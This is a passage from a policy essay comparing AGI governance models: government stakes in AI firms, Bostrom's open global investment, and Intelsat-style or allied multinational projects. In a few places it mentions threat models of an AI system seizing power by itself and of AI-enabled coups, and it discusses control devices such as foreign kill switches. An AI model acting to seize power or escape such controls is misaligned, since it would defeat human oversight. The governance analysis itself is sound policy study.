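Several changes to the design would reduce the conflict, but some would leave the government's financial motive for leniency in place. Non-voting shares would keep officials from running the company, but the government would still lose just as much money from a delay and would keep its regulatory powers. This is probably the worst combination for safety, since the state keeps its motive for leniency and gives up its influence in the boardroom. A golden share limited to safety decisions would give the state influence with little financial reason to be lenient, because the share brings in no money. It would also put a great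 deal of power in one office, and an official could threaten to use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

A separate fund would help if AI regulators neither received its money nor answered to those who did. S. 4825 would partly achieve this. Directors the commission places on company boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Nobody could sue them for doing so, which would leave them free to vote for the $50 billion delay.

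But Congress would both write the safety rules and spend the money. The bill lets Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which Sanders estimated would start at about $1,000 per person. That is consistent with the $7 trillion fund described in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. The $50 billion delay would reduce each payment by less than $4 a year, too little for anyone to notice. If stricter rules lowered the value of the whole industry by 30%, each payment would fall by $300, and people would certainly complain to members of Congress.

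The Commerce Department could face the conflict directly. It holds the Intel shares, tests AI models through CAISI and restricted Fable 5 in June. If it also held shares in AI developers, it would lose money when it decided to withdraw a model. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a conflict that was milder because the commission owned no shares in the companies it regulated.

### Sharing the gains

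The economic argument for public ownership starts from the unequal distribution of wealth. According to Mallaby, the richest 1% of Americans hold nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the poorer half holds 2.5%. If AI replaces a lot of human labour, income will shift from wages to the owners of capital, and most people own little capital. A public stake would give everyone some of that income.

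The stake OpenAI has offered is far too small to make anyone "very rich" unless it grows enormously. Its $42.6 billion value comes to about $125 per American, and a fund that paid out 5% a year would send each person about $6 annually.

Sanders's fund is large enough, but it isn't clear where the cash would come from. Sanders said the fund would not sell its shares and the payments would come from dividends, but he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half. That is more than all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion. Dividends that large would compete with new data centres for cash. This might slow the race, but it would also reduce the growth the fund depends on.

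A government could share the gains through taxes without becoming a shareholder. Dario Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. That would avoid some of the conflict of interest, but the government would still collect more revenue when the companies did well. With shares, though, the public benefits when a company's value rises, even if the company reinvests its profits for years or finds ways to report very little profit.

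### A public voice in the boardroom

Sanders wants public votes as well as public money, so that people have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Congress can already block such developments by law, but it had not managed to pass a federal AI law by late 2026, and it can act only on what it knows. Company directors can learn about models that nobody outside the company has seen, so a public director would have a fair chance of discovering that a developer was keeping its best system to itself, as in Cotra's scenario. That access is a strong argument for board seats, but the government got neither seats nor information rights in the Intel deal.

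Sanders also expects the commissioners to oppose decisions that would put many people out of work, so their votes might slow AI for reasons that have little to do with misuse or catastrophe. Because the commission would have five goals, it could justify almost any vote.

A common owner could reduce racing in a way that separate owners can't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that does not care who wins has no reason to cut safety, and a fund that owned half of every American developer would have little reason to prefer one winner over another. The American Action Forum objects to such common ownership because it fears that federal directors would manage the industry as a whole and that innovation would suffer.

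The bill tries to meet this objection by forbidding the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban when every federal director must pursue the same goals. If courts did enforce it, they might also stop the commission from asking all the developers to delay a dangerous step together, which would leave it unable to use its power to end the domestic race.

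### Favours and pressure

Opponents also expect a government to protect the companies it owns shares in. It could award them contracts or write rules that keep newcomers out, and customers might choose a product to please the White House. Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf show that this fear is realistic. Taylor-Kale answers that public investment is useful where private investors spend too little on something the country needs, such as rare-earth magnets, provided Congress sets clear rules against conflicts of interest and patronage. That defence fits Intel better than OpenAI, since the United States already has several leading AI developers. A government could also invest in challengers. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 partly to support domestic AI start-ups.

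Companies can also offer shares to win favour with the government. Techdirt describes Trump's plan as a demand for "a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Nothing published so far shows that anyone threatened OpenAI over shares, but the company had just delayed a model at the government's request and had obvious reasons to want to please it. If the law required every large company to hand over the same proportion of its shares, none could get better treatment by offering more, an advantage that opponents of compulsory transfers rarely mention.

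S. 4825 would still concentrate power, because seven people would control half the votes in almost every important American AI company. The bill requires them to publish those votes every quarter, and its limit on party membership offers some protection, but one party could still hold a majority of four seats. David Sacks has warned Republicans against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, and Sanders's supporters have just as much reason to worry about a Republican commission.

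In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was able to refuse two military uses of Claude because its directors did not answer to the government. If the administration had controlled half the votes, it could have tried to replace the directors, with no need for a supply-chain designation that Anthropic could challenge in court. Even Intel's supposedly passive terms might not have prevented the government from using its votes against the refusal. They let the government vote as it likes on any proposal that would seriously harm the company's relationship with the US government, and a shareholder vote to uphold Anthropic's refusal could well have been such a proposal.

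## Bostrom's proposal for openly owned companies under state rules

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors in every country, so that ownership spreads across the world. Governments would write the safety rules and promise not to take the companies or their value away from their owners. The state would not need to own anything, whereas Sanders's bill would put half of every large American AI company into a national fund.

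In the latest version of the paper, from August 2025, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo roughly approximates. He would add more foreign shareholders, stronger boards, a government framework for responsible development and firmer protection for investors. He does not claim great confidence in the model. He developed it so people could compare it with better-known plans such as a Manhattan Project for AI, and he thinks it may be most useful as a reason not to nationalize.

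### One company or many

The most detailed version of the proposal has a single American company, "AGI Corp". Governments help it get ahead with subsidies, tax breaks and limits on its rivals' access to advanced chips. It buys competitors, and the US government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. Foreign governments, including those of rival powers, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The board meets more often than most boards and has its own resources for internal oversight. The US government can still ban a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff.

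In the many-company version, governments do not favour one developer or help it absorb the others, so the result is closer to the American industry of 2026. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. If AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is a misaligned system far more capable than people, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical moment, which is hard with rivals close behind.

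Bostrom also separates profits from votes. In his illustration, every share has a claim on profits, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. Suppose AGI Corp issues a billion shares in these invented proportions:

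| Class | Votes per share | Number of shares | Portion of profits | Portion of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900 million | 90% | 31% |
| B | 10 | 99 million | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 35% |

The Class C holders receive a thousandth of the profits and cast more than a third of the votes. A foreign country with 200 million Class A shares receives 20% of the profits but casts only 7% of the votes. Bostrom suggests that the United States could offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports.

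The industry has since moved towards this model. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, and most people could own a small stake in them only through listed investors such as SoftBank. According to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026), OpenAI took a first step towards a public share sale in June 2026. Anthropic completed its own sale in November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware "PBC", or public benefit corporation. Bostrom likes this legal form because it gives directors more room to put the public good ahead of profit.

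Votes have spread much less than shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a special Class N share. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share would let the foundation control the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Both companies have separated votes from profits, but Bostrom thinks that votes and profits should ideally both be widely spread.

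One argument for denying votes to ordinary investors is safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recalls that a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Selling shares to millions more people would probably increase investor pressure. A board that is supposed to stop a dangerous project needs some protection from that pressure, and spreading votes widely would not provide it.

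### Property law, powerful shareholders and short timelines

The first of Bostrom's three reasons for the model is that property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. He contrasts it with America's record on international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war that their countries would keep sharing atomic research afterwards. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then cut off Britain, which had to build its own bomb at great expense. Even a ratified treaty gives limited protection, because Congress can override it with a later law and leave the other country without a remedy in American courts. The Fifth Amendment's protection of property, by contrast, is part of the Constitution, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

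This protects investors' money better than their control, since a government can respect the amendment by paying for what it takes. Bostrom gives the example of the Black hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty promised to the Sioux but the army seized after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. Compensation might satisfy an investor who only wanted dividends, but it would not satisfy a country that had bought voting shares to influence AGI. Bostrom also notes that the United States has frozen or seized foreign owners' assets during security crises. The protection is therefore weakest for investors from rival powers, whose confidence matters most to the model's success.

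His second reason is that wide ownership would give powerful people a personal interest in keeping the peace. Politicians, wealthy families and foreign governments with shares in AGI Corp would lose money if anyone seized or sabotaged it. In an interview with the Kurdish outlet Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he applied the idea to China. If Chinese investors owned shares in American AI companies and Americans owned shares in Chinese ones, he said, each side would gain something from the other's success.

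In the racing model that Bostrom wrote with Armstrong and Shulman, this would lower enmity and let a leader take more care. Suppose a 20% stake in the American company reduced China's enmity from 1 to 0.8. An American leader that was 0.3 ahead could then maintain a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 instead of 0.3. Even this modest gain may be optimistic, because dividends would do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat. Bostrom writes that such a stake is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. He hopes it would make those projects smaller or less urgent, and might prove decisive if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

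The third reason is feasibility. The companies, courts and stock exchanges already exist, private investors would provide the money, and the people who run AI companies would much rather sell shares than lose their companies. An international project would need a treaty and a lot of public money, and negotiations could take years. If AGI is a few years away, an imperfect arrangement available now may be more useful than a better one that arrives too late. The share sales of 2026 support this argument, since they happened without any government adopting the model. The promises not to expropriate are less feasible, because they require a government to give up powers it might want later.

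### The defence-contractor comparison

Bostrom points to the American defence industry as evidence that a government can get the technology it needs without owning the suppliers. Private companies such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing make most of the country's advanced weapons. The government is their main customer, grants security clearances, controls exports and stations its own staff in their factories. It can require them to fill its orders first and can limit foreign investors' holdings, votes and access to information.

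The companies have nonetheless stayed private, which Bostrom attributes to lobbying, jobs for former officials and factories in politically important districts. He expects AGI companies to find it harder to stay private because their profits could be enormous, their workforces could be small, and people might blame them for mass unemployment. He wants wide share ownership to give them the political support that weapons makers get from their factories.

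The comparison is weaker on two points. A weapons maker can hardly refuse its main customer, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. Open global investment would also require relaxing the limits on foreign investors that make private defence companies acceptable to Washington. The officials who barred foreigners from using Fable 5 seem very unlikely to let Chinese investors vote on the next model.

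Bostrom also thinks that the company and the government may have to work together unusually closely if AI starts to improve very fast. Drafting and approving regulations takes time, and many decisions would be new, technical and urgent. He compares this to a military campaign, where commanders use their judgement as events unfold because nobody could write the rules in advance. The company might meet regularly with a government task force, perhaps including the president, have officials on its premises, or answer to a permanent oversight board. At the extreme, the two would form a public-private partnership.

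This sensibly addresses the problem of speed, but it makes the outcome depend on the character of a few people, as Bostrom acknowledges. Those people would include company leaders and the head of state, whom Davidson and colleagues consider among the most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup. People who make urgent decisions together every week may also come to share fears and aims, which would weaken a joint veto.

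### How equal is open ownership?

Bostrom objects that an American national project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere, although nationalization sounds more democratic than private ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate it, line everyone up from poorest to richest and plot how much the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own between them. If *B* is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. In a national project, the first 95.8% of people own nothing, so the curve runs along the bottom of the graph. If all Americans have equal stakes, it then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* = 0.021 and

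*G* = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958,

or about 0.96. The coefficient for world wealth is about 0.89. Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth, and Bostrom puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, open ownership is slightly more equal than a national project, even one in which every American has the same influence, an assumption he calls optimistic.

The gap is small, and the estimate for shares is rough. If a fraction *p* of humanity owns shares, and the coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *p*(1 − *g*). A *g* of 0.8 is plausible, given that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's listed shares. With that value, the coefficient for everyone is 0.91 only if 45% of humanity owns shares. If 20% does, it is 0.96, the same as for the national project.

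These figures describe who would receive the profits. Bostrom extends the comparison to influence, but companies like Anthropic distribute votes very differently from profits. Suppose that all the votes its founders don't hold were spread across humanity with a coefficient of 0.91. The founders are so few that their 50.1% simply reduces everyone else's part of the curve to 0.499 of its former height, and the coefficient rises to

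1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) = 0.955.

That removes nearly all the advantage over a national project. It also understates the founders' power, since whoever holds 50.1% of the votes wins every simple-majority vote. Many smaller investors don't vote, because they own shares through funds. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, and he compares them to elected representatives. The comparison is generous, because a dissatisfied saver can move money to another fund but can't vote the managers out.

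But the Gini coefficient also leaves out the army and police, which a president in charge of a national AGI project would command and Anthropic's founders do not. A national project could therefore be a much greater threat to liberty than the difference between 0.96 and 0.91 suggests.

Bostrom considers whether wide ownership would still matter if AGI made its owners extremely rich. If one investor had 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, the gift would be one galaxy. That is very roughly 100 billion stars, or about ten solar systems for each of the 8 billion people alive. He still prefers wide ownership because wealth on that scale may never arrive, the investor may become less generous, and many people care about having more than others. A rival government is also more likely to feel reassured by shares it already owns than by the prospect of a gift.

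### Two vetoes and a promise not to seize

Bostrom argues that his model would make extreme concentrations of power less likely, partly by creating "a kind of dual veto". He writes that a step would go ahead only if both the company and its host government favoured it, whereas a Manhattan Project would need only the government's approval.

The state's veto comes from its power to ban products and halt development. The company's veto depends on the state being unable to take the company over, so it needs the commitments against expropriation. In principle, the two vetoes are compatible because the state may stop AGI Corp but may not seize it. But some of the measures Bostrom suggests for preventing seizure would also make the company harder to regulate.

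| Device | Company's power to refuse | State's power to stop the company |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges by officials | Slightly stronger | Unchanged |
| Laws or treaties against nationalization | Stronger | Unchanged, if they exempt safety rules |
| Model weights and data centres abroad | Stronger | Weaker |
| Foreign "kill switches" in American data centres | Stronger | Unchanged |
| Influential shareholders | Stronger | Weaker, if they resist costly safety rules |

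Foreign governments could also hold kill switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only while they received signed messages from at least four of them. If the US government seized AGI Corp, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down. The foreign governments could together stop development but could not force it to continue, so the US government would keep its own veto. But the data centres would be on American soil, where government engineers could try to remove the switches, so the switches might only delay a determined government.

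Moving assets abroad is riskier. A developer with its weights and enough chips in another country could keep training after an American ban. The host country could also seize the weights and chips, which Bostrom counts as a last resort for foreign governments if the United States breaks its promises. Seizure would punish the United States, but it would also give a single state control of AGI, which the dual veto is meant to prevent.

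Influential shareholders face a personal version of the conflict of interest that a government shareholder faces. A senator with $1 million in AGI Corp shares would have a good reason to oppose nationalization. The senator would also have a reason to oppose a safety delay if it would lower the share price by 10%, since that would mean a loss of $100,000.

Even if the company were fully protected from seizure, the government could put pressure on it in other ways. Kalash observes that nationalization rarely begins with outright seizure. It more often begins with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls. In 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forced it to withdraw Fable 5, without taking any shares in the company. Bostrom's proposed pledges rule out nationalization, punitive taxes and forced sales by foreign shareholders, so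 they would not have prevented either action. He also expects the host government to want full access to the most capable systems. If the government gets that access, the company may share control over what reaches the public but have no say in what the government does in secret.

The company's veto is also more effective when the company has no rivals. Bostrom notes that if one of several developers refuses to make a harmful product, another may make it instead. He takes this as a reason to prefer one company, or very few, if the developer's judgement is meant to affect what gets made. But if AGI Corp had no rivals, nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist its founders if they abused theirs. The version with the strongest company veto therefore relies most heavily on the state's veto.

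### Objections and replies

Some readers doubted that governments would keep their promises. One argued that Trump had made every American guarantee worthless to foreigners. Bostrom called this an overstatement, because foreign investors were still buying American assets and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not especially high by historical standards. He added that if people trust American property law more than other American commitments, that is a reason to build on property law.

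The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, so they evidently expected to keep their money. But the government had already pressed Intel into handing over stock, and Sanders's bill would go much further. Demand for bonds is weak evidence about control, since bondholders only want repayment.

Another reader pointed out that property rights are weaker in China and companies are less independent, so investors would have little protection in a Chinese version. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable, because by definition it would exist only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable assurances. That is logically fair, but it makes the model hard to test, because if a government breaks its promise, a defender can say the model was never in place.

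A second group of critics thought the model did too little because it contains nothing specific to stop an AI system from seizing power by itself. Bostrom answered that every governance model has this problem and that his at least gives two parties the chance to reject a dangerous system. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence, disagreed. The team had published a plan for halting AI development before superintelligence, which would address the problem directly. Bostrom accepts that his model does not suit anyone who wants a complete stop, but he thinks people are more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

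How much the model matters to this dispute depends on whether a halt is achievable. If it is, selling AGI shares to influential people worldwide would make a halt harder to achieve, because they would lose money from it. The model also adds little protection against misuse by customers or thieves, since Bostrom leaves safety and security standards to governments, and Congress had not yet written any.

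The sharpest objection came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who thinks that the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made the world more dangerous and objects to a plan that would legitimize their fortunes. Dai wrote that Anthropic had offered early supporters a chance to invest when it was worth $1 billion, and that Dai had turned it down so as not to contribute to the risk of human extinction. Dai recalls that these investors would not have had votes, because the manager of a separate investment vehicle would have held them. At Anthropic's November 2026 valuation, a $1,000 investment made then would have been worth as much as $1.3 million, before allowing for the new shares issued after the investment.

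Bostrom replied that society does not usually base people's financial rewards on their effect on extinction risk, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the winners more heavily, such as by adding a 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion, as long as total rates stayed well below 100%. Someone who gained $1.2 trillion would then pay an extra $20 billion, or less than 2% of the gain. A higher rate could raise far more, but a tax on gains would not affect founders' special voting rights, which matter more for the concentration of power.

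Bostrom's general defence is that critics should compare the model with realistic alternatives, such as a national project or a closely held company, rather than with an ideal world of friendly cooperation. That standard is fair, and the model does quite well by it. An American national project would give foreigners no stake, and a closely held company would give one only to investors it had chosen. But the comparison also has to use the version of open investment that is likely to exist, which so far means companies with public shareholders, voting control held by a few people, and no binding promise from the government.

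He also presents the model as a transitional arrangement until full superintelligence. After that, people may need quite different institutions and may have far better advice about how to design them. Another reader worried that the arrangement would become permanent, because the most valuable company in history could protect itself from reform. The commitments against expropriation add to this worry because Bostrom wants them to be as difficult and costly as possible for a government to undo. They would obstruct a later government with good reasons for changing the system as much as one that only wanted to seize the profits.

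## Multinational public-private projects: Intelsat and an allied partnership

Bostrom's model would let foreigners own part of an AGI company but leave its rules to the host government. Under other proposals, several governments would take part in the project itself and hire companies to do the technical work. The main precedent for these proposals is Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Bostrom considers open investment more practical than this approach.

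### How Intelsat worked

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's early history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was to build a global satellite network, because American satellite technology was ahead. Officials also wanted to prevent a private monopoly. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own system, and officials expected that system to neglect developing countries.

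In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build the satellite network with other countries. Telephone companies and other carriers held half its shares and the general public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members put up capital and paid for the satellite capacity they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. Comsat managed the system and hired private firms to build the satellites. A country's firms could expect contracts in proportion to its investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

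Each country's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. The US share could never fall below 50.5%, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over budgets, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the United States needed only another 8.5%, and the Europeans alone could no longer block the decision. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

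The United States had obtained these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in 1973 and ended American control. Comsat lost the management contract after six years. Intelsat had to buy goods and services through open international tenders, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on its board of governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20 governors, a United States with 40% of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to block a decision because any 17 governors could approve one.

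By 1996 Intelsat had 139 members and Comsat's investment share was down to 19%, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a study by Congress's auditors. Some of Intelsat's investors thought it made decisions too slowly to keep up with the market. Private rivals had appeared after President Reagan declared in 1984 that competition was in the national interest, and undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of the telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits. In many countries its part-owner also decided which satellite companies could operate there, much like a government that regulates AI developers while holding shares in them.

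Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005) describes how Congress then made American licences conditional on Intelsat privatising on terms that Congress set. Intelsat transferred its business to a company in Bermuda in July 2001, and four private investors bought it in 2005. The United States had less than a fifth of the shares by the 1990s, but Intelsat could hardly do without American customers, so votes alone understate the power of a dominant member.

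### Lessons for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that several countries can build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance together, and that the leading country can gain more from this than from acting alone. Such a project can also start quickly. Intelsat was founded only two years after the American law of 1962, because its founders were few and left the hardest questions for later. Weighted votes gave the United States the control it wanted while allowing its allies some influence. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a good model if AGI is developed through a multinational project, but they do not claim that it should be.

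MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge large differences between Intelsat and a similar project for AGI. The satellite communications market is worth about $23 billion a year and the AI market more than $600 billion, and AGI would have far more military importance. In the 1960s the American government controlled all the country's rockets and needed little technology from its allies. AI belongs mostly to private companies, which depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. They think this dependence could help, because it gives the allies something to bargain with.

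The United States accepted a smaller role in Intelsat after 1973 because everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. An AGI project might extend the American lead enormously, leaving the United States little reason to give up control when the partners renegotiated. MacAskill and Hadshar mention this possibility but treat it as one consideration among many, which understates how much it weakens the comparison with Intelsat.

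Intelsat also never had to enforce a real monopoly. Under the 1971 agreement, a member that wanted its own satellites had to consult the others, who could only make recommendations. A competing satellite cost Intelsat some revenue, but a competing AGI project could restart the race that a joint project is meant to end.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States run the project day to day and give other countries real influence over a few decisions. MacAskill calls the plan's details "almost certainly off-base", and the series describes the work as a line of research Forethought does not plan to continue.

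The nine founders would be the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, but companies would have no seats or votes.

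Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These include which company to hire, what limits to place on the AI's aims, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The United States would have to persuade five other founders, and any four of them could block a decision.

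MacAskill's draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the rule that six founders must agree. If companies buy all the shares for sale and only shares that carry votes are counted, the United States has 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and can take every major decision without any ally. The founder rule is therefore a more important check than the two-thirds threshold, and a final treaty would have to include it.

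Members would stop training frontier AI outside the project. Under the draft, anyone would need the organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place, and own the resulting models. The hope is that a long lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed a single multinational developer, with a worldwide ban on all others, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023).

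A country outside the project would be in good standing if it trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. It could then buy limited access to the AI and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The financial reward for compliance is modest for most countries. The plan divides half of the reserved shares equally among the countries that qualify. If 180 did, each would get about 0.03% of the project from that half, and most would be far too small to earn a seat on the board.

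MacAskill would invite China to join as an ordinary member. Partly for this reason, Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance to chip production. Something similar happened at Intelsat, where Taiwan's government withdrew in December 1976 and the People's Republic of China joined the following August. But China had no comparable satellite programme to give up then, whereas joining an AGI project would mean closing down or handing over some of its most important research.

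### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield's partnership would include Taiwan but exclude China, because the risk of espionage would be too great. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and receive the aircraft, but the United States leads and gets first access. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

The participating governments and companies would jointly pay for a very large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. Private developers would train the models there under contract. The partnership could run each finished model itself and sell access to users in the member countries. It could also send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. Belfield likens sending out the weights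 to enriching uranium at a central plant and shipping it to power stations, each of which needs inspectors to check that nothing goes missing.

Belfield envisages five stages. Governments would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, since other customers would already have bought the current one. They would then train a model, and pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. In the fourth stage, the remaining private and national projects would join. Companies could still train frontier models elsewhere, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Everyone else would get them a generation late. The last stage would be agreements with rivals such as China.

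In exchange, companies could profit from the models and would get help with land, electricity, permits and protection against spies. Belfield thinks companies would not cooperate willingly without profits, partly because AI executives hold much of their wealth in shares.

The partnership is the last of four institutions in Belfield's scheme. National regulators would check large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would monitor those regulators and could also inspect the partnership. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without approved regulation could not import advanced chips. These arrangements would give those outside the partnership rules to rely on.

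Belfield ranks the alternatives from 1 (best) to 3.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied | Main reason for the allied rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 | Several elected governments would answer for it |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 2 | State-level protection, but more countries involved |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 | A clear lead leaves time for testing |
| Avoiding hostile competition | 2 | 3 | 1 | It could reassure rivals more easily |
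| Keeping the peace | 2 | 3 | 1 | A surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret |
| Resisting misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 | More decision-makers |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 | Many governments and companies would have to agree |

Most of these reasons assume that the allies can restrain the United States, but Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them. The allies would have no formal votes, though they could object or leave. The partnership's high ranks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse therefore depend on how much an ally's departure would hurt the United States. MacAskill's plan deserves those ranks somewhat more, because it lets a group of allies block the most serious decisions.

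### What more governments add

The protection that MacAskill's six-founder rule could provide depends on how likely the allies are to go along with the United States. As an invented example, suppose the United States would attempt a serious abuse with probability 0.1. If each of the other eight founders would independently agree with probability 0.1, the chance that at least five agree is about 0.0004, and the overall chance of abuse falls to roughly 1 in 23,000. If each ally goes along half the time, the overall chance is 0.036. At 80% of the time, it is 0.094, hardly better than under American control alone.

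The last case is plausible because Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defence, and the United States could seek votes from whichever five founders were easiest to persuade. Adding governments helps most when they can refuse American requests without serious harm to themselves.

Both plans would also replace one check with another. Companies in a competitive industry can refuse a government's request, as Anthropic did. Under either plan, a developer that refused would struggle to train frontier AI elsewhere, because of the treaty in one case and the shortage of chips in the other. The public would lose the benefits of competition that Hadshar and Davidson describe in their case against a single Western project. MacAskill lists concentration of power among his main doubts when he compares his plan with well-regulated private companies.

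Requiring more signatures need not make a project too slow to act. If each ally has an 80% chance of answering within a week, at least five of the eight will do so 94% of the time. All eight will do so only 17% of the time, so requiring unanimity would be much slower. Intelsat tried to work by consensus, which was quick when it had few members and slow when it had 139. A joint project could still be too slow if AI began to improve within days, and a simple American majority might then take over many decisions that the allies were supposed to share under the treaty.

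If each of nine governments has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy the model weights, the chance that at least one does is 37%. MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder one part, so that reading them takes six founders. A thief would then have to steal parts from six governments, which on the same assumptions has a chance of about one in a million. This protects weights in storage, but a model in use has to be readable somewhere, and MacAskill wants data centres in several countries. Staff would also know how the models work even if they never saw the weights. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, though several of the others were Americans.

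Belfield would reduce this danger by keeping the cluster in the United States, with American guards and strict vetting. But whoever guards the only cluster can take it over. MacAskill would spread the data centres out, which makes a seizure harder but theft easier. Any layout involves some trade-off between these two risks.

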